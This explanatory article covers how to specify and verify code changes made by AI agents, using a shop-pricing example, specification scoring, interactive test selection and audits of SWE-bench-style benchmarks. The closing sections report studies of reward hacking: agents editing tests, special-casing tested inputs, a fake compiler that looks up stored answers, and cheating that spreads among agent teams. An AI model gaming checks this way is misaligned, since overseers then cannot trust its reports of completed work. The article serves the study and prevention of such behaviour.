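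Listing everything that a file depends on is much harder in a large project. Hossen asked two agents to name the files an approval was based on and to compute a joint fingerprint of them. For one deployment, Codex chose the same correct set of 43 files in all eight runs. Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose four different sets in eight runs, and two of those runs left out all 42 files that described what the deployment would create. Its fingerprints for those incomplete sets were correct, so a checker that recomputed them would have found nothing wrong. Hossen recommends taking the list from a source that the checker can verify, such as the deployment tool's own record of its inputs.

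Protecting `shipping.py` would preserve the line `return exceeds(s, 5000)`, but not the rule that an order of exactly 50 euros pays for shipping. To protect the rule, the owner has to require that `free_shipping` return the same answer as before for every sum. This kind of requirement about behaviour is known as a frame condition.

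## Turning the task description into a specification

A frame condition is part of a specification, which is a statement of required behaviour precise enough for a machine to check. Every check on behaviour needs a specification, even if it is only one expected result. A computer can work out that candidate C charges 90 euros for an order of 100 euros and ships an order of 50 euros for free, but it can't work out that the owner wants the discount and not the free shipping. The task description doesn't settle this because it doesn't mention shipping, and somebody has to fill such gaps before a machine can check the whole change.

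### What the description leaves open

*AM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents working from incomplete instructions, separates ambiguity from missing information. A text is ambiguous when it has several reasonable readings, and information is missing when the text omits a key requirement.

A request to remove duplicates from a list is ambiguous. In a version of this task described in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024), the intended result left out every number that occurred more than once, but GPT-4 wrote a specification that kept one copy of each. A program could therefore satisfy the specification and still do the wrong thing.

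One rough measure of ambiguity is how often two attempts to formalise the same text agree. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, Maji (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini formalise the entry criteria of 96 clinical trials twice, once as a logical formula and once as a short program, and used a verifier to check whether the two matched. They matched in 59.3% of the 91 usable cases and gave incompatible limits for the same variable in another 26.4%. These figures probably overstate the ambiguity of the texts, because one prompt asked for the literal wording while the other told the model to infer limits that the text only implied, and because a model can misread a clear sentence. But a pair of newer models agreed even less often, in 34.4% of cases.

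Everyday requests leave out information just as often. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request to create a file at a certain path that doesn't mention the file's contents, its owner or who may read it. The user may have some of these details in mind, while others depend on the computer.

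The shop's task description has similar gaps. It's unclear, for example, whether the 100 euros includes shipping. This hardly matters now, because orders over 50 euros ship for free, so an order near 100 euros has the same value with or without shipping. It would matter if the owner raised the free shipping limit to 150 euros, but the agent doesn't need to delay the task to settle it now.

The owner would say the invoice must agree with the price, but the description doesn't include that requirement, so candidate A can satisfy a literal reading of the description.

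Rounding is a third gap, since 10% of 10005 cents is 1000.5 cents. The existing program rounds the discount down and the owner hasn't complained, which suggests that the agent should keep rounding down. Lahiri uses "change intent" to mean what somebody wants from an edit to existing software, and includes in it the code, tests and specifications that define the current behaviour. The agent can't rely on the current behaviour for everything, because it includes the fault that the owner wants fixed.

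### Wishes about the world and statements about the program

Even a clear request is usually about something outside the program. The owner wants customers to pay 90 euros, and the function `total` is a means to that. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson based their account of software requirements on this distinction in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997). The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a glossary based on their paper, defines the environment as the part of the real world relevant to a project, and the machine as the computer system that developers build and connect to it. According to Zave, requirements are entirely about the environment. A specification describes what the system does. The textbook chapter *What are requirements?* also lists domain properties, which are facts about the world that hold with or without the system.

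A specification does its job if, together with the domain properties, it guarantees the requirement. For the shop this might look as follows:

| | Statement |
|---|---|
| Requirement | A customer who orders goods for 100 euros pays 90 euros and can see why. |
| Domain property | Customers pay the amount on the last line of the invoice. |
| Specification | For a sum of 10000, the program prints a discount of 1000 and an amount to pay of 9000. |

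If the domain property is false, a correct program can still fail to do what the owner wanted. For example, if the shop's card terminal calculates its own amount, the program could print 9000 and the customer would still pay 100 euros. No test or proof about the three Python files would find this error.

### What must stay the same

"No other file changes" and "no other behaviour changes" are different conditions, since candidate C meets only the first and candidate D only the second.

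Some specification languages have frame clauses, but these usually compare the computer's memory before and after a single run, whereas the owner needs to compare the program before and after an edit. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows a function in the language C with the clause `assigns \nothing`, which means that running the function alters no data outside it. If somebody attached a clause like this to `free_shipping`, candidate C would satisfy it, because the function still only calculates an answer, even though the answer for an order of 50 euros is now different.

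A frame condition must also allow the requested change. This is easy in the shop, because the original program already discounts every order above 10000 cents and none below, so the task only concerns orders of exactly 10000 cents. For those orders, the price should become 9000 cents and the invoice should gain a discount line. For all other orders, the price and the invoice should stay the same. The shipping rule should stay the same for every order.

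A frame condition should normally cover what customers and other programs can observe, and leave internal helper functions free to change. If it required `exceeds` to return the same results as before, it would reject the odd rewrite that treats 10000 as a special case, even though that version of the shop does everything the owner wants.

### From one example to a full contract

Specifications range from a single example to a complete description. Lahiri arranges them by how much behaviour they cover:

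| Form | An instance for the shop | How a machine checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Example | `total(10000) == 9000` | It runs the function on this input. |
| Assertion | `assert total(s) <= s`, placed in `print_invoice` | It evaluates the line whenever the program reaches it. |
| Precondition and postcondition | If `s` is at least 0, `total(s)` is between 0 and `s`. | It evaluates both conditions at each call, or proves that the postcondition follows. |
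| Full logical contract | An exact result for every possible `s` | It proves the statement for all inputs. |

A precondition is a condition that must be true when other code calls a function, and a postcondition is one that must be true when the function returns. Lahiri's range ends with specialised languages whose specifications are complete enough for a tool to generate the program from them. Researchers have used one of these languages to produce verified programs that read 20 standard network formats.

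An example is the easiest form for an owner to understand and confirm, but a wrong program can satisfy it by accident. All four candidates return 9000 for an order of 10000 cents. More general statements are harder to satisfy by accident and can be useful even when they cover only part of the required behaviour. Lahiri reports that postconditions written by language models caught one in eight real bugs in Defects4J, a collection of hundreds of bugs from large Java projects.

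### The shop's three clauses

A full contract for the shop needs three clauses, which apply to every whole number `s` from 0 upwards:

```
price      total(s) = s - s // 10    if s ≥ 10000
           total(s) = s              if s < 10000

invoice    print_invoice(s) prints "Goods" and s,
           then "Discount" and s // 10, but only if s ≥ 10000,
           then "To pay" and total(s), and nothing else

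shipping   free_shipping(s) is true exactly when s > 5000
```

The invoice clause lists every line of the invoice because a clause about the discount line alone would be satisfied by an invoice that omits the amount to pay. The shipping clause is purely a frame condition and gives the old rule in full.

| | Price | Invoice | Shipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | broken at 10000 | broken at 10000 | satisfied |
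| Candidate A | satisfied | broken at 10000 | satisfied |
| Candidate B | broken from 9901 to 9999 | broken at 10000 | satisfied |
| Candidate C | satisfied | satisfied | broken at 5000 |
| Candidate D | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| Special-case rewrite of `exceeds` | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |

A specification is faithful if it covers all the behaviour that the task requires. The task description is about the price, so many people would specify only `total`. The price clause describes that function exactly for every possible order, but A and C both satisfy it, so a specification of `total` alone is not faithful. Adding the invoice clause excludes A. Only the shipping clause excludes C, and nothing in the task description would prompt anyone to write it.

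### Testing a specification

People and models make mistakes in specifications just as they do in programs. A specification is sound if every correct program satisfies it. An unsound one rejects some correct programs, as do tests that require something the task never mentioned. A specification is complete if every program that satisfies it correctly implements the functions it describes, so the price clause is complete even though it ignores shipping. If a specification is incomplete, some incorrect programs will satisfy it.

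Nobody can try a specification on every possible program. Lahiri's 2024 paper therefore tests it on examples, each consisting of an input and a correct output:

1. For soundness, check that the specification accepts every correct output.
2. For completeness, alter each output in up to five ways and count how many of the altered outputs the specification rejects.

```
completeness score = altered outputs rejected ÷ altered outputs tried
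```

For an order of 10000 cents, the correct output of `total` is 9000, which can be altered to give five wrong outputs: 11000, 10000, 9001, 8999 and 0. The price clause rejects all five and scores 1. The weaker postcondition `total(s) <= s` accepts the correct output, so it passes the soundness check, but it rejects only 11000 and scores 0.2. It accepts 10000, which is the fault the owner reported. This test doesn't need a finished program, so the owner could run it before the agent writes any code.

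The method exposed a flaw in a specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements common to two lists. Expert reviewers had rated the specification strong. It required every element of the result to occur in both lists and no element to appear twice, but an empty list always satisfies both requirements. When Lahiri tried the specification on the lists 3, 4, 5, 6 and 5, 7, 4, 10, which share 4 and 5, it also accepted 4 alone and 5 alone. Its overall score was 0.6. The fix is to require that an element be in the result *exactly when* it occurs in both lists.

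Lahiri's tool could check 64 of the 153 specifications in this collection. Its results mostly matched the reviewers' judgments, but it found at least two more that they had overrated. It also found mistakes in the examples, one of which gave the cube of 5 as 25, so when a specification fails the soundness check, the example may be wrong.

Even a specialist can easily leave such gaps. Lahiri's 2026 article on intent formalization offers two assertions for the reading of "remove duplicates" that removes every copy of a repeated number. The first requires every number in the result to occur exactly once in the original list. The second requires the result to include every number that occurs exactly once in the original list.

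For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, they correctly reject the result 1, 2, 3, 4, because 2 occurs twice in the original. That is enough for Lahiri, who uses them only to separate the two readings. But they also accept 4, 3, 1, 1, which contains a duplicate.

The scores are reliable only if the examples are well chosen. Suppose a specification gives the discounted price as `10 * total(s) == 9 * s`. This holds for 10000 and 10010, so the clause would look sound if every example were a multiple of 10. For 10005 the program correctly charges 9005, but the clause rejects that price because 90050 is not equal to 90045. The altered outputs can also mislead. If the order of the shared elements doesn't matter, then 5, 4 is as correct as 4, 5, and accepting it is not a flaw in the specification.

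Preconditions need to be checked too. If the shop's precondition limited `s` to whole euros, candidate B would satisfy the price clause, because its errors all lie between 99 and 100 euros. Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Harness*, score preconditions and postconditions separately for this reason. One of their examples is a function that swaps capital and small letters and leaves other characters alone. A model wrote a specification for it with a postcondition that was too weak. It required only that a small letter become some capital letter, so turning every small letter into Q would have been acceptable. The precondition was also too strong, since it excluded valid characters such as the plus sign. A verifier still accepted the specification because the program satisfied it.

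Misu and colleagues collected 14,936 specifications that had passed a verifier, most of them written by language models. Of these, 22.7% had no postcondition, and only 35.6% both accepted most correct results and rejected most wrong ones. Better models are now available, but the verifier would accept an empty specification from any model.

Another method alters the program instead of its outputs. *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?* (2025) measures completeness as the share of altered programs that fail verification, and reports that this measure agreed well with human judgement. Misu and colleagues object that the score doesn't show which clause to repair. When they removed the faulty precondition from the letter-swapping example, the score rose only from 0.36 to 0.39.

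### Asking the user about examples

Soundness and completeness scores assume that somebody already has correct examples. TiCoder, a system described by Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, gets them by asking the user. A model writes several candidate programs and a set of possible tests. The system then chooses the test that divides the candidates most evenly, asks whether its expected result is right, and discards the candidates that conflict with the answer. It ranks a test by this formula:

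```
score = smaller group ÷ larger group
```

The groups are the candidates that pass the test and those that fail it. For the shop's four candidates, asking about the price of a 99.50 euro order would separate B from the other three and score 1/3. Asking whether an order of exactly 100 euros should have a discount line would separate A and B from C and D and score 1, so TiCoder would ask that first. If the owner says yes, C and D remain. Asking whether an order of exactly 50 euros should ship for free would then eliminate C. The owner would get to D with two short answers, without reading code or having to think of the shipping rule unprompted.

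Fakhoury and colleagues tried the system on 15 programmers, nine of whom worked in academia. Each participant did three tasks, using a different version of the assistant for each, and had to identify the correct program among the suggestions. They succeeded in 40% of cases when they saw all five suggestions and no tests, and in 84% when they first answered yes-or-no questions about two tests.

The improvement is large, but the study was small, and the researchers chose tests that would each expose one or two of the wrong programs. In ordinary use, the model might not produce such helpful tests. If all the candidates make the same mistake, such as forgetting the invoice, no test can separate them on that point, so no question about it will arise.

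Participants who had to type the expected result succeeded in 64% of cases, which was not significantly better than without tests. One task asked for the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, everyone who was shown 0 as the suggested answer agreed with it, but half of those who had to supply the answer typed 3. A wrong answer makes TiCoder discard the correct program, so Fakhoury and colleagues recommend letting users skip a question.

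### Specifications written next to the code

If a model reads the task description and the finished change, writes a specification and then proves that the change satisfies it, the specification may describe what the code does instead of what the task requires. For candidate C, the model might write that orders of 50 euros ship for free, and the proof would succeed even though the change doesn't meet the task's requirement.

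Wang and colleagues tested for this in October 2026, using 500 programming-contest problems with 500 correct and 903 incorrect programs written by people. They gave three models each problem and a program, without saying whether the program was correct, and had them write a specification for a verifier. An incorrect program should fail verification against a faithful specification.

| Model | Correct programs that passed | Incorrect programs that passed | Specification followed the faulty code | Specification was too weak |
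|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 73 of 500 | 83 of 903 | 48 | 35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 126 of 500 | 33 of 903 | 27 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 78 of 500 | 69 of 903 | 36 | 33 |

The last two columns divide the incorrect programs that passed by cause. With all three models, specifications that described the faulty code outnumbered those that were merely too weak, but they accounted for only 3% to 5% of the incorrect programs. More often, the models produced no usable specification. Only about a quarter of the incorrect programs received one that Wang and colleagues could classify as true to the problem. Many of the other specifications had syntax errors, misstated the problem or were too complicated to classify. The exact shares are uncertain because the researchers had switched off the models' extended reasoning and classified the specifications with an automatic procedure that agreed only moderately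 with human judgement.

A pass is still some evidence that a program is correct. With GPT-5.5, 25.2% of the correct programs passed and 3.7% of the incorrect ones, a ratio of about 7. If 60% of changes are correct, as in the earlier calculation for file lists, a pass would raise the probability that a given change is correct from 60% to about 91%. With GPT-5.4-mini, the ratio is only 1.6 and the probability rises to 70%. Contest problems are small and clearly worded, so the figures for real repositories could be quite different.

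Telling the model to revise its specification after a failed proof helps when the program is correct, but if the program is wrong, the proof should fail, and revision can bring the specification closer to the program's faulty behaviour. Wang and colleagues tried a procedure in which the model first worked out the expected behaviour from the problem alone, then revised its specification using the verifier's messages. A second model decided when to stop. Across the three models, the number of faithful specifications for incorrect programs rose from 676 to 799 out of 2,709. For GPT-5.5, however, the revision step itself reduced the number slightly, from 256 to 251.

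Hiding the program from the model prevents it from copying the code, but makes proofs much harder. When the models were given only the problem and the function's name and inputs, 9.3% of the correct programs passed, because the verifier also needs details such as what stays true during each repetition of a loop. For a change to existing software, a sensible compromise is to take the frame condition from the original program and the new behaviour from the task description. The model can then read the edited code for the details of the proof, as long as it can't change what must be proved.

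### Checking a translation into formal language

When somebody has already written down the required behaviour in a clear sentence, the task is narrower: to translate it into formal language without changing its meaning. Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, present a tool called Monty that does this for Java. A model produces five candidate translations, and Monty applies several checks:

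- It compiles each candidate, which exposes faulty syntax.
- It evaluates the candidate on many generated inputs, which exposes statements that crash, for example on an empty value.
- It records whether the program satisfies the candidate on those inputs. A violation shows that the statement and the program disagree, but not which of them is wrong.
- It has a model translate the candidate back into English and compare it with the original sentence clause by clause. This can expose a missing condition, an added one or a contradiction.

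Because the program may be incorrect, Monty keeps both the best translation that the program satisfies and the best one that it violates, provided they resemble the original sentence closely enough. If both exist, it looks for a concrete case where they differ and asks the user about it. The experiments simulated the user with a program that had access to the right answer, so the results don't reflect human mistakes.

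On 416 sentences about Java classes, 85.3% of the first translations by the open model GPT-oss were right, compared with 92.8% of the translations that Monty returned. Stronger models had less to gain. On a subset of 96 sentences, the share of correct translations rose from 88.5% to 95.6% for GPT-5.5 and from 90.6% to 92.6% for Claude Opus 4.8.

The results were much worse for 66 sentences the researchers had deliberately made false or misleading. Of the translations Monty returned, 61.3% were right with GPT-oss and 22.7% with the smaller model Qwen2.5-Coder. Liu and colleagues suggest that models are biased toward statements that look valid. This matters for bug reports because the behaviour they require, such as "Orders of 100 euros or more get 10% off", is false of the program when the work begins.

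Liu and colleagues call a translation faithful if it matches the sentence, even if it doesn't cover everything the task requires. If the shop's owner gave Monty the task description, a translation that added the shipping rule would probably score lower because the description doesn't mention that rule. Comparing a specification with the description can't reveal a requirement that the description omits.

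### Whether only the user can settle the matter

Lahiri argues that only the user can say whether a specification is right, because the intent exists only in the user's head. Councilman and colleagues make the point more formally by describing intent as the set of all programs the user would accept. No computer can test whether a program belongs to this set. A specification defines another set, the programs that satisfy it, and even a good specification usually allows some programs the user would reject.

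The Astrogator system asks the user to confirm a specification written in a restricted language that resembles English, then checks generated code against it. It works on code in Ansible, a language for configuring computers. On 21 tasks, it verified correct code in 83% of cases and identified incorrect code in 92%. The user doesn't need to know Ansible, but can confirm only what the specification mentions.

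Users also make mistakes. Half of the participants who had to supply an answer in the TiCoder task got it wrong, and expert reviewers approved a specification that an empty list could satisfy. The shop's owner may never have thought about orders of exactly 50 euros, and would then have no settled intent until somebody asked.

Automated checks can often show that a specification is wrong without having a correct one to compare it with. They can detect an empty postcondition, a clause that contradicts an example the owner has confirmed, or a precondition that excludes the order named in the bug report. They can also test the original program against the specification. If the owner has reported a real fault and the original program satisfies every clause, the specification fails to rule out that fault. The shipping clause on its own would fail this check, and so would a specification copied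 from the old code.

Models can also do broader audits. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026) prepared 12 pairs of packages, each package containing a specification and its proof. One package in each pair was sound and the other was defective, but all 24 proofs succeeded. GPT-5.6 Sol audited the packages, identifying all 12 defective ones and accepting all 12 sound ones. With only 12 defective packages, the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 76%, and the researchers chose the defects themselves.

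These checks cannot determine whether the owner wants free shipping at 50 euros, but they can reduce the number of questions the owner has to answer. Some questions are also better put to somebody else. The owner knows best what customers should pay, but a technician can check whether the card terminal charges the amount on the last line of the invoice.

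## Testing the change

Once the owner has decided what the shop should do, the most direct check is to run tests on the changed program. Tests can reveal differences that the names of the edited files don't show. For example, candidate C and the special-case rewrite of `exceeds` both edit only `pricing.py`, but a test with a single order of 50 euros can tell them apart.

### Two groups of tests

A code change should add new behavior without breaking existing behavior, so benchmarks grade it with two groups of tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) defines the groups by whether the tests pass before and after the developers' own fix. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original program and pass on the fixed one, while pass-to-pass tests pass on both.

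```
task resolved = every fail-to-pass test passes
                and every pass-to-pass test passes
```

The pass-to-pass tests work as a partial frame condition, since they protect whatever existing behaviour somebody once wrote a test for.

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) used this scheme in *SWE-bench* for 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. They looked for pull requests that had resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests before and after applying the rest of the developers' change, and kept the task only if at least one test went from failing to passing. About 60% of the tasks have only one such test, while the median task has 51 further tests that check existing behaviour. The requested behaviour therefore often gets less testing than existing behaviour.

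The agent sees the issue and the repository, but not the tests used to grade its work. A visible test shows an input and its expected result, so an agent could write code that handles that input and little else. The shop's owner can also hide tests by writing a few before the agent starts and keeping them outside the agent's folder.

### What the shop's tests show

Suppose the owner tests `total` at 99, 100 and 150 euros. All four candidates pass. The table adds three tests from the price, invoice and shipping clauses of the specification.

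| Test | Before the change | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `total(9900)` is 9900 | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| `total(10000)` is 9000 | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| `total(15000)` is 13500 | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| `total(9950)` is 9950 | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| The invoice for 10000 has a discount line | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| `free_shipping(5000)` is false | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |

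Passing tests show that the program gave the expected results for the inputs tried, in the environment where the tests ran. They don't cover other inputs or functions. If an expected result is wrong, a passing test means the program has the same mistake.

Of the four candidates, only D passes all six tests.

### Random inputs and well-placed ones

An owner with no idea where a fault might be could try sums at random, using the price clause to calculate the expected results. Candidate B charges the wrong price for 99 of the 20,001 sums from 0 to 20,000 cents. If every sum is equally likely and the draws are independent, the chance of missing the fault is:

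```
one test:   1 − 99/20,001 ≈ 0.99505
n tests:    0.99505ⁿ
```

| Random tests of `total` | Chance that all of them miss B's fault |
|---|---|
| 100 | 61% |
| 604 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% |

A hundred tests would probably miss the fault, and rarer faults are much harder to find. Candidate A's invoice is wrong for only one sum in this range, so even 1,000 random tests of the invoice would have about a 95% chance of missing the fault.

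In this small example, the owner could test all 20,001 sums, which would show whether the price is correct throughout that range. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. A function that took three such sums would need about 8 trillion tests.

A single test at 9950 will expose B. The pricing rule changes at 10000, so a program with the wrong threshold gives wrong prices between its own threshold and 10000. A test at 9999 would be even better, because it exposes a threshold that is only one cent too low, and the test at 10000 exposes one that is too high. Together, these two tests show whether the threshold is right in any program that starts the discount at a single threshold.

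Choosing a good test input requires guessing what could go wrong, and that guess may rest on the same misunderstanding as the code. To someone who thinks in whole euros, 9900 seems to be the amount just below the limit. An agent that wrote candidate B for that reason would probably test with 9900 too. Random inputs don't depend on such a guess, so they are a useful addition to chosen ones.

### Mutation testing

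The owner also needs a way to judge the tests. A common measure is coverage, the share of the program's lines that run during testing. Full coverage is weak evidence that the tests are good, because the tests at 9900 and 10000 together run every line of B's `total` and still miss its fault.

Mutation testing is more demanding. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, trace it to a 1978 paper by DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward. The tester makes copies of a program, puts one small deliberate fault in each copy, and counts how many of these mutants the tests reject. Some alterations turn out not to affect behaviour, and the score leaves those out:

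```
mutation score = mutants rejected ÷ mutants that behave differently from the original
```

Here are six mutants of candidate D's `total`, which discounts an order if `s >= 10000`:

| Alteration | Tests at 9900, 10000 and 15000 | With 9950 added |
|---|---|---|
| `s > 10000` | rejected | rejected |
| `s == 10000` | rejected | rejected |
| `s >= 9901` | accepted | rejected |
| `s + s // 10` as the price | rejected | rejected |
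| `s - s // 100` as the price | rejected | rejected |
| `s > 9999` | same behaviour | same behaviour |

The original three tests catch four of the five mutants. The surviving mutant charges the same prices as candidate B and shows the owner where a test is missing. Adding a test at 9950 catches it, but a mutant with `s >= 9951` would still survive, so a perfect score depends on which mutants the tester made.

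Yu and colleagues used a language model to make more realistic mutants for SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's subset of SWE-bench. The model wrote plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, then wrote new tests to reject them. Together with tests aimed at coverage, the new tests rejected at least one previously accepted patch in 251 of the 500 tasks, compared with 198 without the mutants.

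In one task, the web framework Django had to send a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test tried only a password that was already text. Twenty-five agents' patches left out the conversion to text and passed that test, but failed a new one that used a password of another type.

### How many passing changes are wrong

Altogether, the new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed the old ones, or 19.8%. The patches came from the 30 leading agents on the benchmark's public ranking at the end of 2025. In 53 tasks, some of the new tests were initially too strict because they required details of the developers' own patch, and Yu and colleagues corrected or removed them by hand. Leaving out those tasks still gives 1,683 rejections, or 15.2%.

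Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, wrote new tests after looking at each submission. Their procedure has four steps:

1. An agent lists the requirements in the task description and notes which ones the existing tests miss.
2. It reads the submitted change and writes a test for each fault it suspects.
3. It keeps a test only if the reference patch passes it and the submitted change fails it.
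4. A second agent, which judges by the task description and not by the reference patch, discards tests that demand something the task didn't ask for.

If any test is left, the submission counts as wrong. The audit covered five benchmarks, including SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, and DeepSWE, for which engineers wrote tests from scratch to avoid the weaknesses of inherited ones.

| Benchmark | Passing submissions | Found to be wrong | Share |
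|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 | 7.6% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 751 | 219 | 29.2% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% |
| All five benchmarks | 4,487 | 1,545 | 34.4% |

The overall share depends heavily on DeepSWE, which supplied almost two-thirds of the submissions. The two studies also report different figures for SWE-bench Verified, 7.6% and 19.8%. One would expect Yao and colleagues' figure to be lower, because they tested a newer model there, GPT-5.6-sol, and required every test to follow from the task description. Neither figure is exact, since both studies relied on language models to write the tests and make many of the judgements, but by either count a substantial minority of passing changes were wrong.

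Tests written in advance were much less effective. On three of the benchmarks, a model wrote tests from the task description, the existing tests and the reference patch, but these tests exposed only 13.4% of the submissions that the full audit had found to be wrong. The owner should therefore write some tests beforehand, so that the agent's solution can't influence them, and a few more after seeing the change.

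To find wrong changes among those that pass the tests, the tool PatchDiff compares each change's behaviour with that of the reference patch. Maintainers also reject changes for reasons other than wrong behaviour. The research organisation METR found that maintainers would not accept about half of the passing changes they reviewed, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*.

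### Tests that reject right changes

A test can also be too strict. In one SWE-bench task OpenAI described in 2024, a user reports that a function in the library scikit-learn ignores its `copy` setting. To pass, a change has to issue a warning with the exact wording the developers had agreed on in a discussion. The agent couldn't see that discussion, so it had almost no chance of passing.

OpenAI asked 93 developers to screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks for such problems, and three developers examined each task. In 61.1% of the tasks, at least one reviewer thought the tests might seriously disadvantage valid solutions. This figure overstates the problem because one overcautious reviewer was enough to flag a task, but OpenAI preferred to discard too many tasks rather than too few. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified all passed this screening.

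Many still had flaws. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit, in which at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks. They found material flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4%:

- In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentions.
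- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra functionality. One set of tests came from a pull request that had fixed three issues, but the description covered only one of them.
- The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

OpenAI chose these 138 tasks because its model o3 didn't solve them consistently in 64 attempts. Unfair tests are one reason a model fails, so a sample of failures will contain a higher share of them than the whole benchmark. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) makes the same objection to using the figure as a general rate. If the reviewers were right, about 82 of the 138 tasks were flawed, which is 16% of the benchmark's 500, and there may be more among the 362 they didn't review.

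OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, describes the method. An automatic filter read the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. Two separate reviews followed:

- Agents investigated each flagged task in its repository, where they could run the tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
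- Five engineers examined each flagged task and, after resolving disagreements, identified 249 as broken, or 34.1%.

OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Unlike the 59.4%, this estimate covers the whole public benchmark, although it would be too low if the filter had missed many broken tasks. It also includes the opposite error, tests that check too little, which the engineers named as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

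A newer audit changed even more tasks. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired or removed 480 of the 731, or 66%:

| Main problem | Tasks repaired | Tasks removed |
|---|---|---|
| The grading software or environment was faulty | 228 | 19 |
| The tests required something the instructions didn't state | 119 | 22 |
| The tests checked too little | 1 | 33 |
| The instructions gave away part of the solution | 18 | 4 |
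| The instructions contradicted the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

Many repairs only adjusted the scripts that run the tests, and the "other" row includes rewording that fixed no defect, so it doesn't follow that two-thirds of the tests were unfair. Unstated requirements and contradictions affected 156 tasks, or 21%.

Dan and colleagues checked the revised instructions by having a second engineer solve the task from them alone. The engineer had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch, and they accepted the revision only if the engineer's solution passed the hidden tests. Any owner with an available colleague could use this check to find unstated requirements.

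Claude Opus 5 passed 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the new version, but some of its passing solutions may still be wrong. Dan and colleagues used strong agents to investigate rejected solutions, which is a good way to find unfair tests but can't find wrong solutions that passed. A separate check for weak tests involved comparing the instructions with the tests, without running anything. Yao and colleagues, who did examine passing solutions, found many more errors in the original benchmark.

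A claim that a test is too strict also needs evidence. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audits 2,265 training tasks and accepts such a claim only if someone writes an alternative fix and the test rejects it. Running the test shows whether it rejects the fix, but a language model still has to judge whether the fix is reasonable.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

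The errors described so far could all be honest mistakes. An agent can also try to pass the tests instead of doing the task, for example by editing a test or by writing code that recognises the tested inputs. Researchers call this reward hacking.

It is hard to measure whether an agent followed the task description or only made the tests pass, because the change may look the same in both cases. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) addresses this by altering the tests of existing benchmarks so that they contradict the task description. It instructs agents to follow the description and stop if a test is wrong, so an agent can pass only by breaking the instructions.

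GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected result was wrong, and 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other. On small programming problems with one wrong expected result, it passed only 2.9%. The models are old now, but the effects of the set-up are still informative. On the small problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 92% when simply asked to pass all tests, but 1% when told to stop and report bad ones. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, letting it end the task and ask for a human cut its rate from 54% to 9%, although this helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less.

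*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used a similar design with newer models. Among agents running on GPT-5.6-luna, 7% cheated when they worked alone. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Most of the difference came from one sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Once an agent had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, the rate rose to 94%.

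Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when shown an accepted cheat it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. So not all newer models have this problem, though Vaid tested only one model from Anthropic. The rates in both studies come from tasks that no honest solution could pass. Agents have less reason to cheat on ordinary tasks, so the share of passing changes that are cheats is probably well below a third.

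*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 achievable tasks, from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. Agents could see tests of individual features, but not a second set that combined those features. They passed nearly all the visible tests and did worse on the hidden ones. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap between the two pass rates grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size.

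Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, which seems too strong, because an agent may try to make its features work together and fail. But in at least one case the failure is hard to excuse, because the agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up stored answers to the visible tests. The distinction matters less to the owner than to the researchers, since the program is wrong either way.

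### What hidden tests and protected files remedy

Hiding the tests makes them harder for an agent to game. In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding them reduced passes on the impossible tasks almost to zero, but it also reduced success on the ordinary tasks, because an honest agent uses the tests to learn what the task requires. Showing some tests and hiding others is a reasonable compromise, provided the hidden ones use different inputs. If the owner gives the agent the details of a failed hidden test and asks it to try again, that test is no longer hidden, so the next attempt needs a new one.

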